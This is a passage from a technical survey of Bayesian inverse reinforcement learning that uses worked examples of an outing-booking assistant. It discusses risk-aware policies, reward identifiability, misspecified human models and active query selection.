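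Choi and Kim also compared the MAP estimate with the posterior mean on simulated maps, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate lost less value on all four problems for which they report both results. The largest difference was 0.16 for the MAP estimate against 2.21 for the mean, and the smallest was 0.41 against 0.50. With a uniform prior, the mean lost less value on one of the four problems, 0.35 against 1.63. The MAP estimate's advantage may come partly from the computation, because the mean was an average of MCMC samples, which is inaccurate if the sampler has not run for long enough.

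The MAP estimate is a reasonable choice when the demonstrator is a reliable expert and the aim is to reproduce what they did. But it doesn't account for how bad a wrong estimate would be, which Omar's assistant needs to consider. Ramachandran and Amir warned that a posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, so the highest one represents it less well than the mean does. Omar's posterior has two equally high peaks, and their rewards for the large museum differ by 30 points.

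### Putting a bound on the loss

For some tasks, a good average is not enough. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift patients out of bed. Before anyone uses it, the hospital would want to know how badly it might do. Their method takes any policy and calculates a bound on its regret:

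1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the value of its best policy and subtract the value of the policy under test.
3. Sort these losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off the loss at the chosen percentile, moving a little further up the list to allow for sampling error.

To bound the 95th percentile of the loss from 1,000 samples, the method takes the 961st loss instead of the 950th, which gives 95% confidence that the bound is not too low. Financial analysts call such a percentile the value at risk. In Omar's case, the 95th percentile of the loss is 4 for the small museum, 8 for the park and 26 for the large museum.

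Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random maps. With one demonstration, the 95th-percentile bound averaged 0.94, on a scale where the absolute values of the reward weights add to 1. With nine demonstrations, it fell to 0.13. On average, 98% of the bounds were at least as high as the true loss. An earlier guarantee by Syed and Schapire gave a bound of 143 after one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. That guarantee holds whatever the true reward is, while the percentile bound depends on the posterior. When the simulated demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the learner assumed its choices were nearly perfect, the bounds were often too low.

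The method can also rank policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the learner one demonstration of safe driving, in which the car changed lanes at random. They then compared three policies.

| Policy | Average collisions | Bound from the posterior | Bound from the worst possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
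| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The last column shows how each policy does under the reward that makes it look worst compared with the demonstration. The safe policy ranks last there because it spent more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. But a reward based on lane position alone is unlikely under the posterior, since it would not explain why the demonstrator kept avoiding cars.

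Trinh, Chen and Brown later used the bound to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations (*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and random behaviour, so people can set a limit as a percentage. In a study with 11 participants, the robot stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states on a simple map and 25% in a driving task. Two simpler stopping rules needed between 45% and 69%. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

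### Trading the average against the worst cases

Finding the policy with the best percentile bound, or value at risk, is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in large problems. The bound also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the percentile are, so a 4% chance of boredom and a 4% chance of a broken leg can give the same 95% bound.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst cases, such as the worst tenth of the posterior. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy with the highest value of

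λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return in the worst cases

Setting λ to 1 gives the mean-reward policy, while setting it to 0 makes only the worst cases count. The calculation is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, and a laptop solved one with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

For Omar, the small museum has both the best average and the best result in the worst tenth of the posterior, so λ makes no difference. If the posterior were instead 90% A and 10% C, the large museum would average 7 but give −20 in the worst tenth, while the small one would give 6 on both measures. BROIL would then book the large museum only with λ above 0.96. With a lower λ, it would book the small one, and Omar would give up 1 point on average to avoid a 10% chance of a miserable afternoon, which many people would accept.

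The result also depends on how the designer measures a bad outcome. In one test, Brown and colleagues used a map of white and red squares with unknown costs and a demonstration that mostly showed a preference for white. When they maximised the worst-case return, the policy took a shortcut through a red square, because a long detour over white squares might cost even more. When they instead measured the return relative to the demonstrator's, which treats the demonstrator's route as a safe standard, the most cautious policy avoided red completely.

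*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous movement. The method improves a policy in small steps, and each step gives extra weight to the candidate rewards under which the policy currently does badly. In one test, three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations were enough for a simulated robot to learn to collect litter.

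| What the robot optimised | Litter collected | Steps in the forbidden area |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mix of average and worst cases, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The mean reward was about as high for staying in the permitted area as for picking up litter, so the robot had little reason to work. Many of the candidate rewards penalised idling there, so a robot that had to do reasonably well under all the candidates collected the litter. As with Choi and Kim's example, this result is for one true reward, so it does not contradict the theorem. Javed and colleagues also report the value of λ that worked best, which an assistant would not know in advance.

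### What caution costs

An assistant that prepares for every conceivable reward may do nothing useful. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway, and a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. BROIL reduces this problem by ignoring very unlikely candidate rewards, but λ can still be too low. In a navigation task, Javed and colleagues found that λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases. Perfect optimisation could not produce that result, and they attribute it to unstable training when only a few bad cases guide the policy.

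Bajgar and colleagues produced the newest figures, using the same 100 gridworlds on which they had checked QVIRL's calibration. They computed two policies from each of three posteriors, a mean-reward policy and a cautious one that maximised the return in the worst tenth of that posterior. They scored every policy against both ValueWalk's samples and the true reward, again with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the best policy under the true reward.

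| Posterior and policy | Average over the posterior | Worst tenth | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 112 | 60 | 75 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 108 | 62 | 76 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 106 | 49 | 71 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 90 | 50 | 67 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | 5 | −86 | −22 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 27 | 14 | 37 |

With ValueWalk, caution made little difference, and the gain in the worst tenth was within the margin of error. With QVIRL, caution lowered the average score by 17 points and raised the worst tenth by less than one. AVRIL's posterior was so inaccurate that caution improved all three scores. Caution therefore seems most valuable when the posterior is wrong, but in practice the assistant can't check whether it is, because it has no ValueWalk samples or true reward to compare it with.

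Bajgar and colleagues also scored the policy that was best for the true reward. It crossed squares that the demonstrations had never covered, so it looked risky to the assistant, averaging only 64 over the posterior and −4 in the worst tenth.

### Exploring when the reward is settled

An assistant that can learn nothing more about the reward may still be able to learn about the world. Suppose Omar lives opposite the large museum and can see from his window whether it is crowded, so he never phones to check. His assistant can't see the museum, and if it only copies him, it will book without checking. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "imitation gap" for this difference in what the two can observe.

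In one example, one of two doors hides gold worth 10 and the other hides a tiger worth −100. Listening at the doors has a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the right door without listening. To an imitator that lacks this knowledge, the expert seems to choose at random. With a discount rate of 0.9, opening a random door is worth −40.5 on average, while listening first is worth 8 if the sound is always reliable.

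Their method, BIG, has three stages. The first infers a reward posterior from the demonstrations, taking into account that the expert knew something the learner does not. Without this correction, an expert who takes a bad road nine days in ten because the good one is closed would appear to prefer the bad road. The second stage adds a prior for the reward of exploratory actions such as listening, since the demonstrations contain no evidence about that reward. The third stage computes a policy that updates its beliefs about the world as it acts and explores whenever the information is expected to gain more reward than exploring loses. No new evidence about the reward arrives during this stage, so the policy needs only the mean reward, for the same reason as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem.

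The results depend on the prior for exploration. If it makes listening almost as rewarding as the gold, the agent listens for too long, and if the two are equally rewarding, it never opens a door. If the prior penalizes listening too heavily, the agent guesses. On a larger map that the agent saw only as pixels, a middle range of priors led to about as much exploration as a hand-written reward. An agent without the prior started by choosing a door at random. In these tests, Vuorio and colleagues gave the agent the correct rule for updating its beliefs and told it in advance which actions counted as exploration. For Omar's assistant, the designer would have to list phoning the museum as an option and estimate how much Omar would mind the delay.

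## Where does the distribution mislead when observations are few?

Planning from the posterior protects Omar only if the posterior gives enough probability to what he wants. The posterior can fail to do this in four ways, and watching him repeat the same choice fixes only one of them.

| Problem | How it could affect Omar | Does more of the same data help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
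| Too few observations | One museum visit barely tests whether he prefers parks | Yes | A prior based on similar people or situations |
| Ambiguity | A and C predict the same choices | No | Seeing him choose in different situations |
| A wrong model of the person | He taps whatever the app lists first | No, it adds false confidence | Inferring his biases along with his reward |
| The true reward is not a candidate | He likes parks, but only in dry weather | No, it adds false confidence | More candidates, and a check of how well they fit |

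### When the prior decides

If Omar chooses the small museum over the park a second time, the posterior becomes 0.495 for A, 0.009 for B and 0.495 for C, which almost rules out a preference for parks. Even if the assistant starts by assuming that 60% of visitors prefer parks, the probability of B falls to 0.027 after two choices and 0.004 after three.

Weak preferences take more choices to detect. If the two outings were worth 6 and 5.5 to Omar, he would pick the better one only 56% of the time. The assistant would need roughly 95 choices before the odds reached 19 to 1 in favour of the right ranking, compared with about two when the values are 6 and 2. But a wrong ranking does little harm here, since booking the worse outing would lose him only half a point.

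The prior has a more lasting influence on outings that Omar has never been able to choose. Suppose most earlier users enjoyed crowded museums, so the assistant starts with probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. After Omar visits the small museum once, the large one has an expected value of 6.1 against 5.9, and the assistant books it. After a hundred visits, the figures are 6.25 and 6, so it still books the large one. If C is true, Omar loses 26 points, however long the assistant has watched him. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general result that a person's behaviour does not constrain rewards in situations the person never reaches.

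A richer prior can carry evidence from one situation to another. The designer could build the reward from features, such as how much Omar enjoys art and how much he minds crowds, instead of giving each outing its own number. If Omar then walked out of a packed café, that would count as evidence against the large museum. The designer still has to guess which features carry over, because Omar may have left the café only to find somewhere to read.

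### When several rewards fit equally well

Ambiguity can remain even if the assistant has seen the person in every situation and knows their policy exactly. The best-known source of it is potential shaping, which changes a reward function R into another one, R′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The person receives a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it, and the two cancel after discounting. Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

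We can apply this to Ruth's trip by giving the lake a potential of 10 in any weather and every other state a potential of 0. The reward for the train ride rises from −4 to −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The reward at the lake falls from 10 to 0 when it is dry and from 0 to −10 when it is wet. The Q-value of the trip is 5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × −10) = 3.2, as before. Ruth's choices would therefore be the same whether she puts up with the train to reach the lake or enjoys the train and doesn't care for lakes.

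The difference matters once the surroundings change. Suppose the lake station closes, and the train turns round there and brings Ruth home. Under her true reward, the ride is worth −4 and she should go to the museum. Under the shaped reward, the ride alone is worth 5, so the assistant books it. Changing the discount rate has a similar effect. At 0.6, Ruth is better off at the museum, but under the shaped reward the lake is worth 3.8 and the museum 1.2. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that rewards which fit the same behaviour at one discount rate can disagree as much as any two rewards can at another.

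*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly how much a policy leaves unknown about the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. On a map of 100 squares with five possible moves, the policy gives 400 independent numbers for 500 unknown rewards.

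Their analysis uses a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the person also gains something from keeping their choices varied. They prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any function v, exactly one reward produces that policy and makes v(s) the value of each state:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The number λ sets how random the choices are, much as 1/β does in the Boltzmann model. Since v can be anything, the policy determines the reward only once we choose v for every state. Setting v to zero gives the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust used as a counterexample.

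A better algorithm cannot remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimator can distinguish between two rewards that generate identical data. Researchers therefore add a convention, such as that staying at home is always worth zero. This leaves a single reward, but it is Ruth's own only if the convention is true of her.

### What different surroundings can reveal

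Observing Omar in new situations can reduce this kind of ambiguity. One choice between the two museums would distinguish A from C. If he picked the small one, the probability of C would rise from 0.468 to 0.843, and if he picked the large one, the probability of A would rise to 0.929.

For longer problems, Cao and colleagues ask when two environments are enough. The person must have the same reward in both, while the transition probabilities or the discount rate differ. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

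w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = u(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w or u is constant. The marks ~ denote the second environment. Knowing the person's policy in both environments then fixes the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition more simply. Identification fails if someone could shape the reward one way for the first environment and another way for the second, and end up with the same function.

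The equation has to hold for every state-action pair, but there are only two unknowns per state, so a pair of environments will usually qualify if the person has several actions with varied effects. However, the theorem assumes exact knowledge of both policies. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward, so the assistant would learn little from two Saturdays with slightly different weather.

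Deadlines can also help identify the reward. On the last step before a deadline, only the immediate reward and a known final payoff matter, while on earlier steps the person also considers what comes next. Cao and colleagues show that comparing behaviour at different distances from the deadline can identify the reward up to a constant, if the actions are varied enough and the person can reach every state. An assistant that can arrange new situations may also choose the ones that best separate the remaining candidate rewards.

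### When the assistant misreads the person

Suppose Omar prefers parks but always taps the first outing in the app, which happens to be the small museum. After ten taps, the Boltzmann model puts the probability that he prefers parks at about one in a billion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own. In that case, more data only makes the assistant more confident in the wrong reward.

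The assistant can also be wrong about which options the person had. If Omar knew the large museum was closed that day and the assistant did not, the assistant would treat his choice of the small museum as a rejection of crowds and give C a probability of 0.797, when the evidence supports only 0.468. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

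Inferring the person's biases and beliefs along with the reward adds many unknowns without adding data. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a problem with ten states and two actions if the reward, the discount rate and the person's beliefs about the world must all be inferred. The policy supplies only ten numbers. If researchers already know the reward, they can sometimes recover the beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) has a more modest aim. Given that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's picture of the world, it examines which actions remain possible in a new situation.

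Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a stronger result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward and a "planner", the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a suitable planner can explain the additional behaviour too.

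When several explanations fit the same behavior, machine learning methods often favor the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider pairs made up of a reward function and a planner, which maps the reward to behavior. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they find three absurd pairs among the simplest.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for Omar |
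|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere | He wants nothing and goes to the small museum anyway |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does, so he never makes a mistake |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates what he does and always picks the worst option |

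Each of these programs needs little more than a description of the policy, while a realistic pair of planner and reward also has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference.

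The true pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, with both the reward and the planner reversed. In Omar's one-step choices, the probabilities depend only on β times the values, so changing the sign of both leaves the probabilities the same. If C is true, the large crowded museum has a value of +20 in the mirror image, and an assistant that believed it would book him the outing he most wants to avoid. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without assumptions about the planner, for every policy the assistant could follow there is a compatible reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

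Part of the argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic pairs are complex. Still, the mirror image alone shows that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what Omar likes from what he dislikes.

One proposed answer is that the designer has to supply "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which no observation can establish. One such assumption is that β, the person's degree of rationality, is positive. This rules out the mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently chooses against it. People must share assumptions like these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Some researchers also infer specific biases, such as short-sightedness, together with the reward. Learning a bias of unknown form has proved harder, though a person's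 reactions to suggestions can provide further evidence about such a bias.

### Biases can make behaviour more informative

If an assistant knows a person's bias, the bias can help it infer the person's reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated belief in their control over chance events. They ran exact Bayesian inference on 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards. When the inference used 30 steps of behaviour and the correct model of the person, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the person revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational person did.

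A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. The last column below converts the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, back into a probability.

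| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, 25% is no better than guessing. Random mistakes can help show how strongly a person prefers one option. If Omar never made mistakes, he would choose the small museum every time, whether he preferred it by 4 points or by 0.1. Because he does make them, he chooses wrongly more often when the gap is small.

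Failing to model a person's bias can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. Suppose Ruth loves the outdoors but thinks only about the morning ahead. The train is worth −4 and staying in is worth 0, so she stays in for five Saturdays running. An assistant that assumes she plans ahead becomes 99.8% sure that she cares mainly about short journeys. The probability it assigns to the true explanation, that she loves the outdoors, drops from 33% to 0.1%. If the assistant modelled her short-sightedness correctly, all three explanations would stay close to a third, because she would nearly always stay in under any of them.

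Chan and colleagues simulated biased people, because nobody can look up a real person's true reward and check an inference against it. They found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes left the posterior less accurate than the prior. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias was enough to avoid this, even if its assumed strength was wrong. It is uncertain how well these results carry over to real people, who have several biases at once.

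A correct model of impatience would not remove the earlier ambiguity either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people whose impatience changes with the length of the delay. Even if they foresee their own changes of mind, their behaviour determines the reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping.

### How large can the error be?

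Skalse and Abate prove that the reward inferred with a Boltzmann model can have the right best policies for that environment even if the model's assumed probabilities are wrong. This requires unlimited data and a person who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. The inferred reward may still rank other policies wrongly unless the only mistake is in β. A model that assumes perfect choices has no such guarantee if it contains any error. The Boltzmann guarantee doesn't cover Omar's habit of tapping the first outing, because his most frequent choice is not his best one.

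Mistakes about the discount rate or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that nearly correct values do not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they expected in the earlier work. The paper measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. If the assumed discount rate or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 on the error can hold for every possible reward. Two rewards at that distance have almost nothing in common.

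Ruth's trip shows that such large errors can arise when large rewards and penalties nearly cancel, because a tiny error in the discount rate then has a large effect on the total. With her original reward, assuming a discount rate of 0.89 instead of 0.9 hardly matters, since the trip appears to be worth 3.12 instead of 3.2. A shaped version of her reward with a potential of 1,000 at the lake makes the train ride worth 896, the dry lake −990 and the wet lake −1,000. The trip is still worth 3.2 at a discount rate of 0.9, but at 0.89 it appears to be worth 13.1.

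Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first show that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, a person's behaviour can be extremely close to the assumed model and still lead to a very wrong inferred reward. But their example alters the behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which seems unlikely to happen by chance.

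They then assume that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the parameters of the reward. Roughly, this means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will never switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. They prove that, under this condition:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the assumed and true behaviour

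where c measures how strong the concavity is, and the divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount rate can cause, but this bound can be very loose. For Ruth's original rewards and discount rates of 0.89 and 0.9, the bound is about 36, while the actual divergence is below 0.001. The theorem gives a reason to keep improving models of people, but an assistant could not use it to work out how wrong its estimate for Ruth is.

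Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed model of a person's behaviour affect the inferred reward, using simulated maps and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the position of the landing pad from the program's behaviour. The closer the assumed model was to the imitated behaviour, the smaller the inference error, and small modelling errors never led to very large inference errors.

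Skalse and Abate criticise this work for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, and for measuring error as the distance between parameters. Two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite order. In the experiments, the unknown reward was also a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of the pad, so large rewards that cancel each other could not arise.

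The two sets of results are compatible because errors can be enormous when every state has its own unrestricted reward, but seem manageable when the reward has a few well-chosen parameters. An assistant can reduce the risk of large errors by using a prior that makes rewards in the hundreds implausible. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the possible rewards, but warn that the true one must remain among them. They recommend combining behaviour with other evidence and inspecting the learned reward before relying on it.

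### When the person is still learning what they like

So far, Omar has known what he likes, but if he has just moved to the city, he may still be finding out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied this situation with a standard model of learning by trial and error. A person repeatedly chooses among four options, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The assistant sees which option the person asks for and decides which one they get, but only the person sees the reward.

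The first experiment compared two assistants that each inferred a person's payoffs from five choices. One knew the person's way of learning, while the other assumed the person already knew the best option and made only occasional mistakes. The second assistant was overconfident. For three of the five ways of learning tested, its posterior gave the true payoffs a lower probability density than the prior had.

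They then trained assistants to help over 50 rounds. The table gives the change in the person's total payoff compared with having no assistant.

| How the person learns | Assistant models the learning correctly | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a payoff of 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
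| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the wrong assumption made the assistant's help worse than no help. The near-optimal learner had little to gain from any help, and the small loss in that row comes from the assistant's imperfect training.

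A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Someone who stays after a win and switches after a loss does poorly alone because they never settle on the best option. But the assistant can infer from each request whether the last payoff was 1 or 0, and so learn the best option on the person's behalf.

An assistant that always books a person's most frequent choice can keep them from learning what they like. Suppose Omar knows that he likes the small museum, tries a park once in the rain and never goes back. If the assistant keeps booking the museum, he may never find out that he prefers parks in the sun. Chan and colleagues tested an assistant that could either act first or leave the choice to the person, and after training it avoided this problem. It tried different options, then watched what the person chose, then stuck with the apparent favourite. The learners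 in these tests were all simple programs, and nobody knows which of them real people resemble most.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Bayes' theorem divides probability only among the candidate reward functions it is given. Suppose Omar prefers museums when it rains and parks when it is dry, but the designer's candidates leave out the weather. If the assistant watches him visit the small museum on five wet days, it assigns a probability of about 0.00002 to a preference for parks. On the first dry day, it confidently books the museum, where his reward is 2 instead of 6.

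In research on travel choices, Tran and colleagues note that when a model omits part of the state, the learned reward can absorb whatever the missing part would have explained, such as travellers' beliefs or constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Milli and colleagues as a warning that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

The assistant can sometimes detect the problem by checking how well its best candidate predicts the person's choices. If it watches Omar on three wet days and three dry ones, it sees him choose the museum three times and the park three times. That sequence has a probability of 0.12% under each of A, B and C, but 1.6% under a coin toss, so all three candidates predict his choices worse than chance. An assistant that also infers β would conclude that β is close to zero and that its candidates explain almost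 nothing. It could then leave the choice to Omar.

This check would not have helped after the five wet days, when A and C predicted every choice well. A good fit is evidence only about the conditions in which the assistant has watched the person. The check also can't show which assumption is wrong, because a person may seem unreliable if the model omits a feature or a bias, or if the person really is careless.

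Adding candidates makes it more likely that the true reward is among them, but it also brings back the ambiguity that a smaller set avoids. One compromise is to give some probability to a candidate under which Omar's choices look random. That candidate would gain probability whenever the specific candidates predict his choices badly.

### What if there is no single true reward?

A more basic objection is that the person may not have a reward function for the assistant to find. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, none can fully represent what a person values. The posterior does not account for this possibility because it only represents uncertainty about which reward function the person has.

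Spizzirri also argues that choices are weak evidence of values. A person may choose something out of deep commitment, on a whim or to fit in with others, and the record looks the same in each case. More records of the same kind do not reveal the reason.

The usual technical reply is to keep several goals separate and discard only the options that are worse than another option on every goal. Spizzirri objects that this postpones the problem, because the assistant must eventually choose one of the remaining options. To do so, it must weigh the goals against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask the person, and asking becomes impractical when there are many decisions.

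For a task like planning Omar's afternoon, asking him seems a good solution. He has to pick one outing anyway, and a ranking that works for outings doesn't have to settle how he weighs liberty against equality. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people supervise, and aims the argument mainly at more autonomous systems.

Behaviour can also give some evidence on the question. If Omar usually picks the museum over the park, the park over a concert and the concert over the museum, no fixed set of values for the three outings can explain his choices, because the museum would have to be worth more than itself. He may be torn between goals that he can't compare, or his mood may have changed from week to week.

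## Which demonstration or comparison should the assistant ask for?

Omar's assistant could watch him choose the small museum over the park a hundred times without learning whether he minds crowds. If it can question him before booking anything, it can pick a situation where his answer would show whether he does. It could ask for a demonstration, such as what he would do on an afternoon when the small museum is closed, or for a comparison, by describing two outings and asking which he prefers.

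An assistant that chooses its own questions needs an acquisition function, a rule that scores every possible query. The assistant asks the highest-scoring query, updates the posterior with the answer, and scores the queries again. Researchers have proposed several such rules, and some that look sensible can make an assistant repeat a useless question indefinitely.

### Asking where behaviour is uncertain

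Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano introduced active IRL in 2009. Their assistant asks for the person's action in the state where it is least sure how the person behaves:

score(s) = H(Π_s | D)

Here D is the record so far, and Π_s is the list of the person's action probabilities in state s. H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.

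*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this score picks the wrong state. The example has two states with two actions each, and β is 2.

| State | Reward of first action | Reward of second action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action known | 5 or 7, equally likely | 1 | 1.000 |
| Best action in doubt | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) | 0.860 |

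In the first state, the person takes the first action, which is the better one, either 99.97% or 99.9994% of the time. These two possibilities are equally likely, so their entropy is one bit. In the second state, there is an 82% chance that the actions are equally good and a 9% chance for each that it is the better one, which gives an entropy of 0.860 bits. The assistant therefore asks about the first state, even though the answer can't change which action it should take there.

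Lopes and colleagues sorted the probabilities into bins. With ten equal bins, the two values in the first state would share a bin and score zero. But an action the person takes either 65% or 95% of the time would still score a full bit, even though it is the best action in both cases.

### Asking where a mistake could be expensive

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a state by how much the assistant might lose there. They take Brown and Niekum's percentile bound on regret and calculate it separately for every starting state:

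score(s) = 95th percentile of [V*(s) − V^π(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy from state s, and V^π(s) is the value of the assistant's current policy, both under a reward drawn from the posterior. The assistant asks for the right action in the highest-scoring state and stops once every score is below a chosen safety threshold. Policy entropy has no comparable stopping rule.

One example is a map of coloured squares, where the robot has seen a single demonstration that ends on green. With both methods, the robot first asks about the same square in the bottom right corner. With policy entropy, it then asks about a square beside a blue one. The risk score is higher beside a yellow square, because a robot starting on the right-hand side has to cross blue, so a dislike of blue can't change its route.

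In simulated maps with 48 features, this method reduced regret faster than policy entropy did. Brown and colleagues also tested it in a driving simulator, where they gave the demonstrations themselves with a keyboard. As they added demonstrations, the queries moved towards rare situations that the earlier driving had not covered.

The robot can also use the same risk score to choose behaviour for a person to criticise. It acts out its current policy from the riskiest state, and the person marks the good and bad parts. An earlier method chose these performances by information gain. It learned more from each one but took 866 seconds to choose, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk score.

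The risk score can assign a loss to the wrong decision. Suppose Ruth takes one of two trains to the lake and then one of two walks. One train is worth 2 to her and the other −2, while one walk is worth 10 and the other −10. The assistant knows these values but not which train or walk is the better one, so it chooses at random. With a discount rate of 0.9, its expected loss is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 starting from the station and 10 starting from the lake. The score is higher at the station, so the assistant asks about the trains, even though 9 of the 11 comes from the choice of walk.

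If the two starting points are equally likely, its expected regret is 10.5. Learning the right train reduces this to 9.5, but learning the right walk would have reduced it to 1. This example follows one from Bajgar and colleagues, who still consider the method a strong option and found that it did well in their experiments.

### The jail that one method never leaves

If the assistant could watch Ruth's whole outing from the station, it would see both choices. Whole demonstrations are also more natural in tasks such as driving, where a person would rather drive for a minute than label many unrelated snapshots. Cui and Niekum similarly note that people aren't used to working out the best action in a single state without context.

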